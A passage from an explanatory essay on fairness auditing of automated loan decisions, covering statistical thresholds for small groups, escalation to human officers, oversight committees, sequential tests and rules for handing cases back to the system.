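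They also simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. The algorithm kept the patient's existing dosing rule until the data showed with high confidence that a new one wouldn't make low blood sugar more common. One to five months of data were enough for a safe improvement. This resembles a human fallback because the old way of deciding continues until there is evidence for the new one.

Splitting the data is a serious drawback for a very small group. If the bank has 40 good payers from the group and puts half in each part, only 20 are left for the test. That is fewer than the minimum of 29, so the algorithm would always return "No Solution Found". With an even split, the group would need at least 58 good payers.

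The number of good payers needed also depends on the statistical method. Thomas and colleagues use standard methods such as Student's t-test and Hoeffding's inequality. If a system refuses none of ten good payers, a t-test gives an upper bound of zero on the refusal rate because the sample contains no variation, so ten people are enough for the system to pass. Hoeffding's inequality makes fewer assumptions but requires 150 good payers, even if the system refuses none of them. The exact bound in the table above avoids both problems.

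"No Solution Found" also applies to the whole model, so if the bank included a separate constraint for a group of 20, it would never get a model for anyone. To use this method as a trigger, the bank has to identify in advance which groups are too small, leave out their constraints and send their cases to officers.

Later work has extended the method, but it still needs data. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply it to representations, processed versions of data that other developers use to build their own models. They train a second model to produce the most unfair results it can from the representation, and approve the representation only if the resulting gap stays below the user's limit. They also say that an algorithm which constantly returns "No Solution Found" has no value.

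*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which concerns the later effects of decisions, makes a similar point and also requires that, if a fair and useful model exists, the chance of finding one should approach 100% as the data grow. This requirement is of little use to a group whose data will never grow. *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (2026) presents a method that compares a fixed list of policies while gathering data, and that can also return the result that none of them satisfies every group's constraint.

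### Uncertainty about the single case

A bank can also escalate individual applications when the system is unsure about them. In *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested a similar trigger on 2.77 million past decisions by their employer, Waymark, which coordinates care for Medicaid patients. Their method blocks a recommendation if the predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay exceeds about 3.8%. It kept 87.9% of the decisions, and the rate of harm among these was 1.15%, compared with 1.82% overall.

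This shows that the method can pick out riskier cases, but not that blocking them would have prevented any harm, since the decisions had already been made. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average, so it could fail for a small group.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs flag files that don't resemble the training data, so they seem better suited to rare applicants. But as Goetz and colleagues warned, they can fail on the same people as the system. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that detection gets much worse when a misleading feature is strongly correlated with the outcome in the training data. Such correlations also cause a system's confident errors.

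*FairOD* (2020) warns that detectors can also make the opposite mistake and unjustly flag members of minorities. This does little harm if a flag leads to a quick, careful review, but much more if staff treat an unusual file as a sign of fraud.

Of the four triggers, the upper bound is the best main rule because it depends on both the amount of evidence and the results. Uncertainty about the individual case is a useful addition because it can catch a majority applicant with an unusual file, whom a group trigger would miss.

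### Who sets the limit, and for which groups

Statistics can't determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Tang and colleagues say that the tolerance depends on the legal, ethical and practical context, and Singh and colleagues suggest looking at how unfair decisions were before the system was introduced. If a bank's officers wrongly refuse about 9% of good payers in larger groups, a limit of 5% could move applicants from a system that wrongly refuses 7% to officers who wrongly refuse more.

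People who gain from automation shouldn't set the limit. Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations*, propose an independent oversight committee whose members understand both machine learning and the field where the organisation is using it. The committee would oversee a small trial before a wider launch, and the organisation would review the committee's membership at least once a year. A bank should also include people from the affected groups, who know what harm a refusal or a long wait does. The committee should set the limit before it sees any results.

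The committee also has to choose the groups. If the bank combines enough characteristics, everyone belongs to some group too small to test, so escalating every member of an untested group would mean escalating almost everyone. The committee needs a short list of groups with a reason for each, such as legal protection or evidence that the usual predictors work differently for that group. The bank can then escalate an applicant if any listed group they belong to fails to meet the threshold. If the list includes an ethnic group, the bank will need legal advice on direct discrimination.

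A longer list gives more groups a chance to pass by luck. If the true rate were just over 10% in each of 20 groups, about one of them would pass. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% chance of error by the number of groups. With 20 groups, the minimum size rises from 29 good payers to 57, and the group with 10 refusals out of 200 now fails. It would pass only if the list had six groups or fewer.

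Members of that group could reasonably object that their group fails only because the bank also tested other groups. The bank doesn't need the correction if it promises each applicant 95% confidence about their own group, but it does need the correction to say with 95% confidence that none of the groups it has cleared is over the limit.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) offer a more efficient correction for overlapping groups. They repeatedly resample the test data, record the largest error across all groups each time, and use these errors to set bounds that hold for every group at once. The bounds can still be very loose for small groups.

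They also looked for unusually high false positive rates in 58 groups in the COMPAS data. They used a weaker guarantee here, allowing about 10% of the flags to be false, because they consider wrongly clearing a system worse than wrongly flagging it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) limits the expected share of false flags in the same way. A bank could follow this approach by requiring strong evidence to clear a group and weaker evidence to start an investigation.

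### What the officer does

The bank escalates a case because it can't vouch for the score, so the officer should decide from the application file before she sees any score. She also needs the authority to approve the loan and time to phone the applicant. The bank should mix escalated applications with ordinary ones and not tell her which are which. This keeps her caseload from consisting only of escalated cases and gives the bank enough decisions about larger groups to measure her accuracy.

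The bank should calculate how many staff it needs before it settles on a threshold, since a stricter limit sends more groups to the officers. If it escalates 600 applications a month and each takes 40 minutes, it needs 400 hours, or four officers who each have 100 hours a month for reviews. If it assigns only two, each application gets 20 minutes and the review may become a formality. Adding 150 ordinary applications to the review takes another 100 hours. If the bank doesn't have enough hours, it is more honest to escalate fewer groups than to spend less time on each application.

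Applicants also need a deadline for the officer's decision, such as five working days. If the officer misses it, the case should go to a senior colleague. It should not become a refusal, or go back to the automated system without anyone telling the applicant. The bank should publish the average waits for escalated and for ordinary applications, so outsiders can see whether the fallback has become a disadvantage.

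The bank can check the quality of an officer's work even though it can't measure how fair she is to a small group. A second officer could decide a random tenth of the escalated files without seeing the first decision. At 600 applications a month, that means 60 files and 40 hours of work. If the two officers disagree on 15 of the 60, an applicant's result depends heavily on who reviews the file. The bank could also mix in old applications whose outcomes it already knows, and check how long officers spend on each file and what reasons they record.

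### When the system may take over

Without an exit rule, a temporary fallback could easily become permanent. The bank can run the system in the background while officers decide, and record what the system would have done. It could recalculate the upper bound every month and hand the group's cases to the system once the bound falls to 10%. But monthly testing would give an unfair system many chances to pass by luck.

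*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) provides tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring. The tests treat the evidence as a series of bets. In a simple version for the bank, the group starts with a score of 1. The bank multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, for each good payer the system would have approved, and by 0.05/0.10, or one half, for each good payer it would have refused.

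If the system's true rate of wrongful refusals is 10% or more, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The bank can therefore check the score every day and let the system take over as soon as it reaches 20. This takes 56 good payers if none are wrongly refused, and each wrongful refusal adds about 13 more. If the true rate is 5%, it takes about 180 good payers on average. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which develops a similar test with explicit stopping rules, finds that results remain ambiguous when a system is close to the limit.

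Suppose 60 good payers from the minority get loans each year, and each loan takes two years to show whether the borrower repays. The bank would typically need about five years to collect repayment records for 180 good payers. If it replaced the model in the meantime, the score would have to go back to 1.

The rule for ending human review is harder still to write because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose 100 applicants would repay, and officers wrongly refuse 20 of them. The system would also refuse 20, including 12 of those the officers refuse. The bank sees repayment only for the 80 who got loans, of whom the system would have refused 8. It therefore calculates that the system wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, when the true rate is 20%. The more often the officers and the system refuse the same good applicants, the lower the calculated rate will be.

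To find out about the others, the bank would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse. Morse and colleagues suggest something similar for hiring. If applicants need a score of 90 to get a job, the employer could also hire a small random sample of those who scored between 80 and 90. It could follow rejected applicants' later careers on LinkedIn too. A bank might check whether the people it refused repaid another lender, where the law permits.

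Lending to a random sample of applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff is a good idea for large groups, but it yields little data on small ones. If the bank would otherwise refuse 30 minority applicants a year, 15 of them narrowly, and lends to a fifth of those 15, it gains three cases a year. It also learns nothing about wrongful refusals among people with much lower scores.

The exit from human review could be gradual. Basu and colleagues suggest starting with a strict threshold and relaxing it as evidence accumulates. For groups that may never provide enough evidence, the committee should decide again at fixed intervals, perhaps every two years, whether human review is still justified.

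### Three justifications that can disagree

Suppose the bank is deciding what to do about the group of 40 good payers. It has no record of how officers treat this group, so it estimates their error rate from groups it considers similar:

| Wrongful refusals of good payers | System | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 5% | 9% |
| Highest plausible rate | 15% | 12% |

If the bank places the burden of proof on whoever deploys the system, officers should decide, because the bank hasn't shown that the system stays below 10%. If it prefers the option with the less harmful worst case, it would also choose the officers, because their worst case is 12% and the system's is 15%. But if it wants the lowest expected harm, it would choose the system, because the officers would wrongly refuse about 40 more of every 1,000 good payers.

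If the officers had never dealt with anyone from this group, their highest plausible rate might be 20%. Avoiding the worst case would then also be a reason to use the system, and the burden of proof would be the only reason to escalate.

The officers haven't shown that they stay below 10% either, so that argument works only if one of the moral reasons for holding software to a higher standard applies to the bank.

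Worst-case caution is most persuasive when there is almost no data. If the bank has tested the system on three good payers and it approved all of them, the upper bound is still 63%. Himmelreich and colleagues compare the pessimist's test to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But applying maximin properly requires the worst case for the officers as well, and the pessimist's test includes only the system's.

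Minimising expected harm takes both options into account, along with the harm caused by waiting. But the estimates for a tiny group come mostly from assumptions about other groups, and a bank that wants to automate can choose assumptions that favour automation.

The burden of proof is the best default because outsiders can check whether the bank has met it, but it needs an exception for cases where people are known to do much worse than the system. The bank could escalate a group only if the upper bound on the system's error rate is above both the limit and the officers' error rate for similar groups. The exception would matter at the hospital where doctors misdiagnose 53% of typical cases, because the system there could fail any reasonable limit for a small group and still do better than the doctors would.

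### Delay, friction and reviewing only refusals

Instead of full escalation, the bank could respond to a failed test by delaying the system for everybody until every group passes. This is reasonable if the missing data will arrive within months. If one group will only ever have 20 members, delay would be levelling down, because it would withhold the system from the other groups without benefiting the small one.

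Selective friction, which shows the officer the prediction with a warning, saves little or no staff time. It makes sense when the system is probably much better than the officers, as at the hospital. When nobody knows whether the system is better, selective friction exposes the group to a score the bank can't vouch for.

The bank could also let the system approve loans by itself and send only its proposed refusals to an officer. If the system approves 420 of the 600 applications, those applicants get an answer at once, and officers review the other 180, which takes 120 hours instead of 400.

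This arrangement also limits wrongful refusals, even without data on the group. A good payer is refused only if the system and the officer both refuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals can't be higher than the system's own rate. It can't be higher than the officers' rate either, as long as they decide as they would without the system. If the system would wrongly refuse 15 of 100 good payers and officers overturn 9 of those refusals, 6 are still refused. Each overturned refusal also becomes a loan whose outcome the bank can observe, which provides some of the evidence needed for an exit.

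The bank would have to hide the system's decision from officers and mix in other files to keep them from simply confirming the refusals. It would also lend to more people who can't repay, because an applicant would need only one approval out of two. Escalating only refusals is still better than full escalation for a lender that worries mainly about wrongful refusals. The lender can also apply the rule to every applicant without recording anyone's ethnicity, if it can afford the extra reviews.

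The choice is harder when both kinds of error are serious. In cancer screening, the dangerous mistake is often a missed cancer. If doctors checked only the scans the system flagged, they would reduce false alarms but find none of the cancers the system had missed. To find those, they would have to read the scans the system had cleared, which are usually the great majority.
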